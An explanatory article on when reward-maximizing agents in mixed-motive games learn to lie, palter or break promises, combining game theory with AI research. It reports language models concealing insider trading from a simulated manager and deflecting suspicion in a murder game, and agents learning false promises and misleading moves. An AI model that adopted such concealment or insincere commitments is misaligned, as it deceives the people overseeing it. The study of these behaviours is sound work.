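# When reward maximization in mixed-motive games produces deception and broken commitments

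## Mixed-motive games, lies and broken promises

A mixed-motive game is any situation in which what each party gets depends on the others' choices as well as its own, and the parties' interests partly agree and partly conflict. A buyer and a seller both want a sale, but they want different prices. Two countries fighting a common enemy both want to win, but each would rather the other did the hardest fighting. Such players have reason to inform one another so that they can coordinate, but they also have reason to mislead one another, since each can gain at the other's expense.

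Since the late 2010s, researchers have put artificial agents into many mixed-motive games, often with no goal except a high score for themselves. Some of these agents lied, feigned interest in things that were worthless to them, or broke agreements, though nobody had rewarded them for dishonesty itself. Explaining when this happens requires some game theory, some machine learning, and more care than usual in defining a lie.

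### The prisoner's dilemma

Game theorists describe a game by its players, their strategies and their payoffs. A strategy is a plan for every situation that can arise in the game, and a payoff is a number that represents how much a player values an outcome. In the best-known example, the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect (cheat) without seeing the other's choice. In each cell below, the row player's payoff comes first.

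| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If Column defects, Row gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Row therefore does better by defecting whatever Column does. The same holds for Column, so two players who reason this way get 1 each, when both would have got 3 by cooperating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) gives the general condition for this dilemma as T > R > P > S, where T is the temptation payoff for defecting against a cooperator, R is the reward for mutual cooperation, P is the punishment for mutual defection, and S is the "sucker" payoff for cooperating with a defector.

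Mutual defection is the only equilibrium of this game, meaning the only set of strategies in which no player gains by changing its own strategy alone. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player could switch to defection and collect 5 points instead of 3. Those 2 extra points are the deviation gain, the immediate gain a player gets from breaking an agreement that the other keeps.

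Suppose the players may talk first, and each promises to cooperate. The promises do not change the payoffs in the table. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) uses the game to separate problems of information from problems of commitment. Both players already know all the payoffs, so better communication would not help them, but a way to bind themselves to cooperate if the other does would. Even a listener who believes the promise does better by defecting. A false promise therefore benefits the player who makes it only if the listener cooperates when it expects cooperation, perhaps from habit or because the two will meet again. In that case, the false promise raises the cheat's payoff from 1 to 5 and lowers the listener's from 1 to 0.

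There is less room for deception in games where the players' interests agree completely or conflict completely. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road might get 3 each if both keep to their right and 0 each if only one does. A driver who lies about which side she will take hurts herself as much as the other. In chess, one player's gain is always the other's loss, so talk is useless. As Dafoe and colleagues observe, any message one side would want heard is one the other side does better to ignore. Poker players do bluff, but with bets, which put their own chips at risk. The prisoner's dilemma lies between these extremes because both players want to avoid the 1, 1 outcome, but each would still like to be the only one who cheats.

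Most games are mixed-motive. There are 144 distinct games with two players and two moves each, if one counts only how the players rank the outcomes, and Dafoe and colleagues note that the overwhelming majority contain some common interest. They also found that machine learning and reinforcement learning papers focus more on pure conflict than economics papers do. Around 10 to 15% of their citations of multi-agent work went to studies of pure conflict, compared with 2% for economics papers. Many of the field's celebrated results come from games such as chess and Go, in which players never have to decide whether to keep a promise. *Even More Deception* (2026) points out that real systems of several AI agents are unlikely to be purely cooperative, and gives negotiation as one example.

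### Agents that learn from reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes its situation, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. At first its actions are close to random. After each round of experience the training algorithm adjusts the agent so that actions which led to higher reward become more likely and the others less so. What the algorithm pushes upward is the expected total

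$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r^i_t\right]$$

where $r^i_t$ is the reward of agent $i$ at step $t$, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. With several agents in one environment, the reward functions determine what kind of game it is. *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025) gives the usual division: a game is cooperative if all agents have the same reward, adversarial if their objectives directly oppose each other (typically with rewards that sum to zero), and mixed-motive if neither holds. Where agents can talk, a message is one more action. The algorithm treats the sentence "I will not attack you" as it treats moving an army, by what reward followed.

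The sum above has no term for whether a message is true. If a true message and a false one lead the other players to behave in exactly the same way, they earn the same reward, and training gives the agent no reason to prefer the true one. Training makes a false message more frequent if it brings a better response, and rarer if other players check it and retaliate. Honesty therefore affects what the agent learns only where it changes the reward. The same applies to agents that plan by searching through possible moves and predicted replies for the option with the highest expected reward. This does not imply a preference for deception, and the same procedure produces an honest agent in a game where honesty earns more reward.

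The partners in training are often copies of the agent. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines self-play as interaction with copies or past versions of oneself. *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* (McKee and colleagues, 2020) reports that most earlier work on mixed-motive games trained agents either through self-play or together in fixed groups. Each copy collects its own reward, so identical agents can cheat each other as readily as strangers can. Self-play also determines what kind of listener the agent learns to talk to. After many games of receiving false messages, a copy may have learned to ignore them, while a human who meets the agent later may believe them.

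### Four kinds of dishonesty

Suppose a buyer would pay up to 100 for a used bicycle, a limit economists call her reservation price. The seller asks for her limit, and she says it is 80. This is a lie about a fact, because it contradicts what she knows. Now suppose she instead says that a nearby shop lists the same model at 80. It does, but she knows the shop sold its last one a week ago. Her statement is true, yet it leads the seller to believe that she has a cheaper option.

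Philosophers call such a misleading truth a palter. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2014) distinguishes paltering from lying, because the palterer says only true things, and from omission, because the palterer tries to create a false impression rather than just failing to correct one. The 2016 version of the study found that negotiators who paltered were likely to claim more value than those who told the truth, but at a higher risk of deadlock and damage to their reputations.

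It is not settled whether the buyer's claim that "80 is the highest I can go" is a lie. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of a lie as a statement that the speaker believes is false, made to another person with the intention that this person believe it. The philosopher Thomas Carson drops the intention and instead requires that the speaker vouch for the statement's truth. He argues that when two hardened negotiators both expect such claims to be false, neither is vouching for them, so neither is lying. For measuring what agents do, it is much easier to test whether a statement contradicts the speaker's own information, because an experimenter who knows the buyer's limit can apply that test mechanically. The test does not show whether the seller believed the claim, which requires separate evidence.

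However, the mechanical test never catches paltering, which is misleading someone with true statements. Most deception benchmarks also overlook it in language models, the systems behind chatbots. In *From Hallucination to Scheming*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 50 of these benchmarks. All 50 tested for fabricated content, nine tested for omission, and only three touched on paltering. A good honesty score may therefore show only that a model avoids outright falsehood.

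Two allies in a war game agree to leave the province between them empty. One promises to keep her army out next turn, but she has already written the order to invade, so her promise is insincere. *Lying by promising* (Marsili, 2016) counts a promise as insincere, and therefore as a lie, only if the speaker does not intend to keep it or believes that he will not. In another game, the same player makes the same promise and means it, but she invades after her ally sends his troops to a distant front and leaves the province open. She has broken a commitment, but she did not lie when she made it.

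The ally loses the province whether the promise was insincere or was sincere and later dropped, and an observer who sees only the message and the move cannot tell which happened. Distinguishing the two requires a record of what the player planned when it sent the message. The difference also matters for prevention, because a rule that an agent may announce only what it currently plans to do would block insincere promises but not sincere ones that are later dropped. Park and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, accordingly require that an honest commitment be honest when the speaker makes it and that later actions uphold it.

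### What "deception" means for a machine

A lie is a statement, but deception means causing someone to have a false belief, which can be done without saying anything, as with a feint in football. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) describes the standard philosophical view that deception requires both a false belief in someone else and an intention or goal on the deceiver's part to produce it. Some philosophers allow that one can deceive by accident, but many use the milder word "mislead" for that.

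People disagree about whether a trained network has intentions. Park and colleagues avoid this dispute by defining deception in terms of behaviour. Under their definition, a system deceives if it regularly leads others into false beliefs and doing so promotes some result other than an accurate picture of the world. Applying the definition requires showing, over many cases, that the system's outputs leave others with false beliefs and that those beliefs serve whatever outcome its training or operation promotes. In their example, language models playing the killer in a text-based murder game often said how sad it was that the victim had died. The remark was not false, but it made players who had not witnessed the murder less likely to identify the killer.

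Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, uses a toy case to show that a system's outputs alone do not establish what mechanism produced them. One coin flip determines whether a system trades on inside information, and a second determines whether it admits this. A quarter of the time the system trades and conceals it, but nothing in the system selected the concealment for its effect on anyone. A rule that labels single outcomes would classify this as deceit. Park's definition is less prone to this error because it requires a systematic link to some outcome, but it does not specify what inside the system produces the link.

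Claims that a system intends to deceive need evidence about the internal cause of its output. Shi and colleagues give a functional standard: the system pursues an objective, represents the fact that misleading the listener would advance it, and selects its output on that basis. One test is to vary what the listener already knows, since a speaker that conceals something in order to mislead should have less motive when the listener knows the truth anyway. Shkolnikov ran this test on two openly available language models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, in a simulated trading firm where a manager asks whether inside information reached the trader. When the manager did not already know, the preference for hiding it was 33 percentage points higher in Gemma and 13 points higher in Qwen. The manager's ignorance therefore had a causal effect, but its size depended heavily on wording. With positively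 framed questions, the gaps were 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen, compared with 8 points and 1 point with negatively framed ones.

Asking the system afterwards what it had intended gives much weaker evidence. When Shkolnikov told models to secretly choose one of ten options and reply only "DONE", no choice existed anywhere in the model's state, and later answers about "the" choice spread over all ten. When the prompt specified the secret choice, the models gave that option about 99.9% of the probability. A language model asked what it meant to do when it made a promise may likewise make up an answer on the spot, so a researcher who wants to call the promise insincere needs a trace of the plan that dates from the time of the promise or earlier.

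A definition between these two is that an agent deceives when it causes a false belief because that belief serves its goal. This definition does not require conscious purpose, but it requires more than a series of convenient falsehoods, since the agent must cause the false beliefs because they are useful. The formal account by Ward and colleagues, which *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) restates, also tries to test for intentional influence through observable behaviour. Agents trained on reward are in one respect easier to judge than prompted language models. Shkolnikov could not establish where a language model's deceptive objective came from, because either the prompt or the training text could have supplied it. When an agent learns only from its own score in a game, the designers have specified the objective, so researchers still have to find out only whether misleading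 others raised the score.

Whether reward maximization produces lies and broken promises depends on three measurable features of the game. The first is how much the players' interests conflict. On the narrow road, a successful lie loses the liar 3 points, while in the prisoner's dilemma a false promise can bring in 4. The second is whether the listener acts on what it hears, because a message that changes nobody's move earns nothing, true or false. The third is whether dishonesty may reduce later rewards. Breaking a promise to a cooperator gains 2 points immediately, so it lowers the player's total if it loses more than 2 points in future dealings. An experimenter can vary any one of these features, hold the others fixed, and count the lies and broken promises.

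## How far a self-interested speaker can be believed

A listener has good reason to discount messages from a speaker it knows would gain by misleading it, so the degree of conflict between two players also affects whether messages change anyone's move. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much information gets through when one player privately knows a fact, another has to act on it, and the two can communicate only by cheap talk. Sending a cheap-talk message does not itself lower the sender's payoff or bind anyone, and the listener cannot check the message when it arrives.

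### A budget request

Suppose a manager knows how much money her project needs, and head office must decide how much to grant. The need, $\theta$, is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, in millions of dollars. Head office wants the grant, $a$, to equal the need. The manager wants $\theta + b$, where $b$ is her bias, and both sides know how large $b$ is. Each side loses the square of the distance between the grant and its own ideal:

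$$u_{\text{listener}} = -(a-\theta)^2, \qquad u_{\text{speaker}} = -(a-\theta-b)^2$$

The manager and head office both want larger grants for larger needs, but the manager always wants somewhat more than head office would choose to give.

A manager won't be completely honest even when $b$ is small. Suppose $b$ is 0.05, so she wants 0.05 more than she needs. If head office believed every request, a manager who needs 0.40 would ask for 0.45 and get exactly what she wants. If head office subtracted 0.05 from every request, she would ask for 0.50. Any code that revealed her need exactly would have the same flaw, because she could send the message for a need 0.05 higher than her own.

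The argument relies on the manager being able to exaggerate by just the right amount. *Lecture 4: Cheap Talk* (Wolitzky, 2024) gives an example in which the only possible needs are 0, 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4. With a bias of 3/16, a manager who needs nothing misses her ideal grant by 3/16 if she tells the truth and by only 1/16 if she claims 1/4, so she lies. With a bias of 1/8 or less, claiming the next step up would overshoot her ideal by at least as much as the truth falls short of it, so she gains nothing by lying.

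When the need can be any number, the players can create coarse steps themselves by being vague. The manager reports only which of several intervals her need lies in, and head office grants the midpoint of that interval. Crawford and Sobel proved that every equilibrium of their model has this form. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in their *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, repaired errors in the proof that such equilibria exist, but the theorem itself was correct.)

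To find the intervals, call their boundaries $\theta_0 = 0 < \theta_1 < \dots < \theta_N = 1$. A manager whose need falls exactly on the boundary $\theta_n$ must be indifferent between reporting the interval below and the interval above. If she strictly preferred the higher report, managers with slightly smaller needs would prefer it too, and they would stop sending the lower one. Her ideal grant must therefore lie halfway between the two midpoints:

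$$\theta_n + b = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{\theta_{n-1}+\theta_n}{2} + \frac{\theta_n+\theta_{n+1}}{2}\right]$$

This rearranges to

$$\theta_{n+1} - \theta_n = (\theta_n - \theta_{n-1}) + 4b$$

so each interval is wider than the one below it by $4b$. If the lowest interval has width $w$, the widths of all $N$ intervals add up to $Nw + 2N(N-1)b$, and this total must be 1. Since $w$ has to be positive, $N$ different messages can carry information only if

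$$2N(N-1)b < 1$$

For $b = 1/20$, the left side is 0.6 with three messages and 1.2 with four, so the manager can use at most three. The lowest interval then has width $(1 - 0.6)/3$, about 0.133, and each interval after it is 0.2 wider than the one before.

| The manager reports a need between | Head office grants |
|---|---|
| 0 and 0.133 | 0.067 |
| 0.133 and 0.467 | 0.300 |
| 0.467 and 1 | 0.733 |

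The manager whose need is 0.133 has an ideal grant of 0.183. This is 0.117 above the lowest grant and 0.117 below the middle one, so she is indifferent between the two, as the condition requires. Large requests are the least precise because an exaggerating manager would want to imitate them.

A smaller bias allows finer reports, but the number of messages rises slowly, and even a bias of 1/100 allows only seven. Two messages require $4b < 1$, so with a bias of 1/4 or more the manager cannot say anything credible about her need. This is true even though both sides would prefer large grants for large needs to large grants for small ones.

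Game theorists call the result babbling. The messages carry no information, so the listener ignores them, which leaves the speaker no reason to make them informative. Babbling is an equilibrium of every cheap-talk game, including those with better equilibria, so even two players with a bias of only 1/20 could get stuck with meaningless messages. Crawford and Sobel argued informally that players would settle on the most informative equilibrium. Wolitzky describes a later test, by Chen, Kartik and Sobel, that supports them. An equilibrium passes if a speaker in the lowest state would not want to prove that she is in it, even if she could. For example, a manager who needs nothing would like a grant of 0.05. The three-message equilibrium gives her 0.067, which she prefers to the 0 she would get by proving her need. She would get 0.2 with two messages and 0.5 with babbling, and she would rather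 prove her need than accept either, so only the three-message equilibrium passes.

The manager's incentive to exaggerate also hurts her. In the three-message equilibrium, head office's average squared error is about 0.016, compared with 0.083 if it had to guess. Wolitzky shows that the speaker's average loss is always the listener's plus $b^2$, so the manager's is about 0.018. If she could bind herself to complete honesty, she would lose only $b^2$, or 0.0025. She would accept such a constraint before learning her need, but would want to exaggerate once she knew it.

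The bias limit of 1/4 applies when the players have a single number to talk about. With two or more, even a speaker with an extreme bias may be credible about comparisons. In an example Wolitzky takes from Chakraborty and Harbaugh, a seller has two goods and wants only to sell one of them. The buyer compares the good with an outside option, and the value to the buyer of each good and of the outside option is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The buyer has no reason to believe a claim that a good is excellent, but the seller can credibly say which of the two is better. The better good is worth 2/3 on average, so the chance of a sale rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Naming the worse good would produce the same chance, so the seller gains nothing by lying.

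### Vague statements and false beliefs

The manager in the budget example does not deceive head office. She would like to exaggerate, and head office ends up poorly informed, but nobody holds a false belief. When she reports a need between 0.133 and 0.467, the report is true, and head office concludes exactly what it justifies. The resulting grants are too high for some needs and too low for others, but right on average. The conflict of interest makes her reports vague, and a larger conflict would make them uninformative.

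Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, distinguishes lies, deception and damage, which this example could easily confuse. He too calls a message a lie if it contradicts what the speaker knows. A message is deceptive if another message would have left the listener with beliefs closer to the truth, and damaging if another message would have led the listener to a better decision. He proves that any pattern of needs and grants that can arise in equilibrium in Crawford and Sobel's model can arise without lies, and likewise without deception.

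The same pattern can arise even when managers lie. Suppose managers with needs below 0.133 all write "0.4" on the form, those in the middle interval write "0.8", and the rest write "1". Most of these numbers are false, but if head office knows the custom, it is not misled and makes the same three grants as before. Sobel gives inflated letters of recommendation as an everyday example.

In this equilibrium, a truthful report can still serve head office worse than a false one would. If the need is 0.14, the manager truthfully reports the middle interval and receives 0.300, an error of 0.16. The lower report would have brought a grant of 0.067, an error of only 0.07. This happens whenever the need lies less than 0.05 above one of the two boundaries, or one time in ten. Head office can foresee this, but it can avoid it only by ignoring the manager altogether, which would make its grants less accurate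 on average.

Wolitzky's lecture also contains an example, from work by Lipnowski and Ravid, in which lies do leave a fully strategic listener with worse beliefs. An adviser earns a commission of 1 for selling product 1 and 2 for selling product 2. Only one product is right for the client, and each is equally likely to be that one. The client gains 1/3 from buying the right product, loses 1 from buying the wrong one, and gets 0 from buying nothing, so the client buys only if at least 75% sure that a product is right. In equilibrium, the adviser always recommends product 2 when it is the right one, and also recommends it a third of the time when product 1 is the right one. A client who hears "product 2" is therefore exactly 75% sure that it is right, and buys it half the time.

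When the recommendation is false, the client is 75% confident of something untrue, and the truth would have corrected this. This is deception under Sobel's definition. But the adviser earns nothing extra on average from the lie, because recommending product 1 always earns a commission of 1, while recommending product 2 earns 2 half the time. If clients followed recommendations of product 2 more than half the time, advisers would always recommend it and the recommendation would stop being informative. Wolitzky doubts such equilibria are robust, because the adviser has to lie at different rates for the two products despite having no personal reason to care which one suits the client.

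*Credulity, lies, and costly talk* (Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, 2007) defines deception more narrowly than Sobel does, as inducing false beliefs by communication and exploiting them. A belief counts as false only if it departs from what the speaker's actual strategy justifies. Deception in this sense is impossible in equilibrium, because equilibrium listeners know the speaker's strategy. The two accounts differ about single cases, but in both a fully strategic listener is right on average. A speaker can therefore gain systematically from false beliefs only if something keeps the listener from being fully strategic.

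### Credulous listeners

Kartik and colleagues add naive listeners, who take messages at face value. In their main example, a financial analyst knows what a stock is worth and wants the market to value it higher. Suppose the true value is 100, the analyst wants 105, and half of all investors are naive. She announces 110. The naive investors believe her, while the others know her strategy and subtract 10 to get 100. The market's average valuation is therefore the 105 she wanted.

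In general, if the true value is $x$, the bias is $b$ and a share $\alpha$ of the audience is naive, the message $m$ has to satisfy

$$(1-\alpha)x + \alpha m = x + b$$

which gives $m = x + b/\alpha$. The rarer naive investors are, the more the analyst exaggerates. If only one in ten is naive, she announces 150. The other nine still read this correctly as 100, the market average is again 105, and the few who believe her overvalue the stock by half. Credulity in a small minority is therefore enough to reward exaggeration, and that minority bears all the harm.

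This result depends on the analyst caring only about the average response. With a single listener who might or might not be naive, her equilibrium message is the same, but she no longer gets what she wants, because a strategic listener's valuation is too low for her and a naive listener's is too high. Her expected loss is $b^2(1/\alpha - 1)$, which is 25 if the probability that the listener is naive is one half and 225 if it is one in ten. She cannot tone the claim down, because a strategic listener who expects an exaggeration of 50 would read an announcement of 140 as a true value of 90. Kartik and colleagues point out that the listener does not have to be naive, and that it is enough for the speaker to believe, perhaps wrongly, that the listener might be.

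Both versions assume that values have no upper limit, so the analyst can always inflate further. When the scale has a maximum, as with the budget requests, speakers with high values run out of larger claims to make, and even strategic listeners cannot tell them apart.

Credulity also changes who wants the conflict of interest removed. If all of an investment bank's listeners discount its research, the bank is harmed by biased analysts, because the bias makes their reports less informative without moving the market in the bank's favour. Such a bank would want to separate research from banking voluntarily. A bank with some naive clients can profit from the bias, so a regulator may have to force the separation. Kartik and colleagues cite evidence that real analysts' conflicts of interest lead to overoptimistic recommendations, that these deceive some investors, and that investors respond differently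 to the same recommendation. Their model accounts for all three findings, whereas the model with only strategic listeners does not explain why anyone is fooled on average.

### Speakers who might be honest

A careful listener can also be misled if it does not know what kind of speaker it faces. Suppose that 80% of advisers always tell the truth, 20% call every product good, and half of all products are good. Out of 100 products, advisers call 60 good, and 50 of those are good, so a careful client who hears "good" is 83% confident in the product. That confidence is misplaced when a dishonest adviser is selling a bad product. If every adviser were dishonest, the word would carry no information and the client would stay at 50%, so dishonest advisers can mislead clients because the honest ones make the word credible.

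Economists have built several models on this idea, which Kartik and colleagues compare with their own. In Morgan and Stocken's model, the speaker either shares the listener's interests or has an upward bias, and the listener does not know which. If the possible bias is small, reports of low values are fully credible, because a biased speaker does not want to report a low value. The speaker can convey high values only as broad ranges. In Sobel's earlier dynamic model, a speaker with opposed interests tells the truth in the early periods to build credibility, then uses it to mislead the listener.

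An experimenter could distinguish the two explanations by recording the listener's actions over many rounds and checking whether the errors cancel out. A listener who is uncertain about the speaker's honesty will make errors in single cases, but will still be right on average if they correctly estimate how common dishonest speakers are. A credulous listener will be wrong on average, always in the direction the speaker prefers.

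### Messages that cost something

The discussion so far assumes that every message is equally easy to send, whether it is true or false. When a message is harder to send for those who would be lying, it can be believable even if the conflict of interest is severe. The standard example is from Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973). Employers cannot observe how productive an applicant is, and every applicant wants to look productive, so simply claiming to be productive is useless. Education can be evidence of productivity even if it teaches nothing relevant, as long as it is harder for less productive people.

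The lecture slides *Spence's Job Market Signaling Model* describe two groups of workers, with productivities of 1 and 2. A length of education $y$ costs the less productive group $y$ and the more productive group $y/2$. Employers pay 2 to anyone with at least $y^*$ of education and 1 to everyone else. If $y^*$ is 1.5, a less productive worker would get 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 by studying and 1 by not studying, so they don't study. A more productive worker gets 2 − 0.75 = 1.25 by studying, which is more than 1, so they do. Each group's choice reveals its productivity, so the employers' beliefs are correct and nobody is deceived.

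Any $y^*$ between 1 and 2 works. Below 1 the less productive workers would study too, and above 2 nobody would. This leaves infinitely many equilibria in which studying perfectly reveals each worker's productivity, as the course notes *Signaling and Screening* (2009) emphasize, and some of them waste much more effort than others. Signalling can even leave the productive workers worse off than if nobody could signal. If 80% of workers were productive, a competitive employer would pay everyone 1.8 without signalling, while the best a productive worker can do with signalling is 1.5.

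Farrell and Rabin, in a 1996 review of cheap talk, suspected that most information sharing does not happen through costly signals of this kind. But speakers may still have reasons not to lie when they make ordinary claims. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, lists three: audits that might end in a penalty, the work of falsifying records, and a personal dislike of lying. He extends Crawford and Sobel's model with a penalty that grows with the size of the lie, $k(m-\theta)^2$, where $m$ is the claim, $\theta$ is the truth and $k$ scales the penalty.

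With $k = 1$ and the manager's bias raised to 1/4, the level at which cheap talk conveys nothing, Kartik's formulas give the following equilibrium.

| True need | What she claims | What head office grants |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| anything above 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.83 |

Nearly every claim is false, yet head office works out the exact need in about two-thirds of cases. A manager who needs less than 0.66 is penalized for lying and gains nothing from it, but telling the truth would not help her. If she needed 0.28 and said so, she would get only about 0.11, because head office expects exaggeration and corrects for it. Managers with the largest needs all claim the maximum, so head office cannot tell them apart and can only grant each the group's average need.

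A larger penalty for lying brings claims closer to the truth and shrinks the group at the top. When the penalty is very small, almost everyone claims to be near the top, so claims are extremely inflated. The penalty needed to make talk informative depends on the bias. In the equilibria Kartik studies, any positive $k$ makes claims partly informative at a bias of 1/4, but at a bias of 1/2 they stay uninformative unless $k$ exceeds 1/4.

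Kartik also shows that the chance of a credulous listener works much like a lying cost, because a wildly inflated claim could lead to a response that is too high even for the speaker. If she thinks the listener will take her at face value with probability $q$, the effect is mathematically the same as a lying cost with $k = q/(1-q)$. This deters only exaggeration beyond what she wants the listener to believe. A penalty for any departure from the truth must come from another source, such as an audit or her conscience.

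## How a learning agent comes to mislead

A speaker gains from exaggerating to a credulous listener only if it finds a claim that works. An artificial agent can find one by trial and error or by planning with a model of how the listener would react to each message.

### Planning around another agent's guesses

*A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) simulates a buyer and a seller who meet once. The buyer starts between an apple and an orange, which lie at the ends of opposite corridors. It walks to one fruit and eats it, gaining $r - d$, where $r$ is the fruit's value to the buyer and $d$ is the distance walked. The seller sees the distances and the choice but does not know the buyer's tastes. It then sets a price $m$ for each fruit. The buyer buys one, gaining $r - m$, and the seller earns $m$. The buyer's values for the two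 fruits add up to 10, as do the two distances and the two prices.

The simplest buyer treats its two choices as unrelated. It walks to whichever fruit has the larger $r - d$. Because the totals are fixed, it picks the apple whenever its value for apples exceeds the distance to the apple. A seller who knows this can infer the buyer's tastes from its walk. If the buyer walks 8 steps to the apple, apples are probably worth at least 8 to it, so the seller prices the apple just below 8. Computer scientists call this inference inverse reinforcement learning because it works backwards from behaviour to rewards.

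A more sophisticated buyer has a model of this seller, an ability that psychologists call theory of mind. Before moving, it simulates what the seller would infer from each possible pick and what prices would follow. It values picking fruit $a$ first as

$$Q(a) = r(a) - d(a) + \sum_i P(i \mid a)\,\big[r(i) - m^*(i, a)\big]$$

where $m^*(i,a)$ is the price the seller would set for fruit $i$ after seeing pick $a$, and $P(i \mid a)$ is the probability that the buyer would then buy fruit $i$. In words, a pick is worth what the buyer gets from it now plus what it expects to gain from the later purchase. Nothing in the formula rewards deceiving the seller. The seller's beliefs matter to the buyer only because they determine the prices.

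Suppose the apple is 1 step away and the orange 9, and the buyer values apples at 0.5 and oranges at 9.5. Alon and colleagues build some randomness into the buyer's choices. Without it, their equations give these totals:

| First pick | Gain from first fruit | What the seller infers | Price of the orange | Gain from buying the orange | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orange | 0.5 | Oranges are worth at least 9 | 9 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
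| Apple | −0.5 | Apples are worth at least 1 | 5 | 4.5 | 4.0 |

The price is 5 because a seller who sees the apple picked thinks apples could be worth anything from 1 to 10. An apple priced at $p$ sells with probability $(10-p)/9$, so the expected revenue is $p(10-p)/9$, which is highest at $p = 5$. That leaves 5 for the orange.

The buyer therefore eats a fruit it dislikes, at a small loss, to save 4 on the one it wants. It has made no statement, so it has not lied. Its choice still counts as deception, because it picked the apple to influence what the seller infers, and the seller now rules out the buyer's true value for apples. In this example, though, the buyer gains from hiding its liking for oranges, not from the false belief itself, because a seller with no information would also charge 5 for each fruit.

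Alon and colleagues measure how much a buyer gives away by the mutual information between its tastes and its first pick,

$$I(r; a) = H(a) - H(a \mid r)$$

Here $H(a)$ is the uncertainty about the pick before one knows the buyer's tastes, and $H(a \mid r)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards, which is zero if the choice contains no randomness. When the apple is 1 step away, the simplest buyer picks it for nine tastes out of ten, and its choice reveals 0.47 bits on average. When the fruits are equally far away, its choice reveals a full bit. The planning buyer picks the nearby apple whatever its tastes, so its choice reveals nothing. When the apple is 7 steps away, the distortion is smaller, and the planning buyer starts to favour the apple at a value of about 7.5 instead of 7. Some earlier researchers had produced concealment by adding a bonus for low mutual information to an agent's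 reward, whereas Alon and colleagues used mutual information only to measure how much the buyer's choices revealed.

The seller one level up models the planning buyer. It knows that even a buyer who prefers the other fruit would pick an apple 1 step away, so it learns nothing from that pick and prices the fruits equally. But walking to the distant fruit is now stronger evidence of a preference for it, because only a buyer with an extreme preference would give up the bluff.

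The next buyer, which has a model of the sceptical seller, therefore has few options. If it walked to the orange it wants, the seller would heavily overprice oranges. So it keeps taking the apple, although this no longer fools anyone, much as the manager in Kartik's model has to exaggerate because head office expects it. Alon and colleagues describe this buyer as cornered, with only minor ruses left, mostly when the fruits are about equally far away. The seller no longer holds a false belief, but it still lacks the information that the buyer hides.

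Scepticism can also be a mistake. Each agent in the model assumes that the other reasons exactly one level below it, so a sceptical seller ignores honest evidence when it meets the simplest buyer. In a repeated version of the game, Alon and colleagues found that agents with misplaced sophistication stopped trusting each other and lost reward. They also stress that theory of mind does not produce deception by itself. The buyer deceives here because it loses whatever extra the seller charges. If the seller wanted to please the buyer, the buyer could use the same planning to make its tastes clearer.

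### Learning to talk by trial and error

An agent without a model of the listener can discover a useful lie only by accident, and only if the listener already responds differently to different messages. If both agents start by behaving randomly, their messages carry no information at first and may never do so.

In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (2018), Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues trained pairs of agents to divide a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries. Each agent had a private value for each kind of item. The agents took turns proposing a division until one accepted the other's latest proposal, and if they ran out of turns, neither got anything. In one condition, the agents saw each other's proposals, which were binding. In another, they saw only strings of arbitrary symbols, a form of cheap talk, and had to accept or reject proposals they couldn't see.

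Self-interested agents did not learn to use the symbols and mostly repeated a single one, whatever the items were. Together they earned 75% of the highest possible joint reward, compared with 77% without a channel. Cao and colleagues trained classifiers to recover the agents' private values from the messages. With self-interested pairs, the classifiers were right 21% of the time for one agent and 25% for the other, where guessing would give 20%. When each agent received the sum of both rewards, the classifiers recovered the second agent's values 81% of the time, and the pair earned 99% of the possible reward.

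Crawford and Sobel's theorem leaves room for partly informative messages between agents whose interests differ only moderately. In the budget example, a manager can send informative messages until her bias reaches 1/4. For trained agents, the counterpart of this bias is the misalignment between their reward functions, as *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) points out, and this misalignment comes in degrees. Cao and colleagues cite the theorem to explain the failure, but they overstate it by reading it to show that no communication is to be expected once interests diverge by a finite amount.

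The rules of the bargaining game offer a better explanation. When its proposal is hidden, an agent can promise the other the cherries and still assign itself everything, and the self-interested agents did propose to take all the items on every turn. The listener cannot punish the broken promise, because the game ends when the listener accepts. This resembles the false promise in the prisoner's dilemma more than it does the manager's budget request. Cao and colleagues similarly conjecture that repeated play would help, since an agent could then retaliate if a message did not match the accepted proposal.

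Later experiments confirm that self-interest alone does not prevent agents from learning to communicate. Condorelli and Furlan (2023), in *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, trained a speaker and a listener together on Crawford and Sobel's game. The pair came close to the best equilibrium and communicated about as much as the theory allows. *Emergent Communication under Competition* (2021) reports that standard algorithms can produce communication between partly competing agents, and that agents communicate more when they are more cooperative. The lack of communication in Cao's experiment therefore reflects its particular rules and training.

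### Listeners that stay the same and listeners that learn

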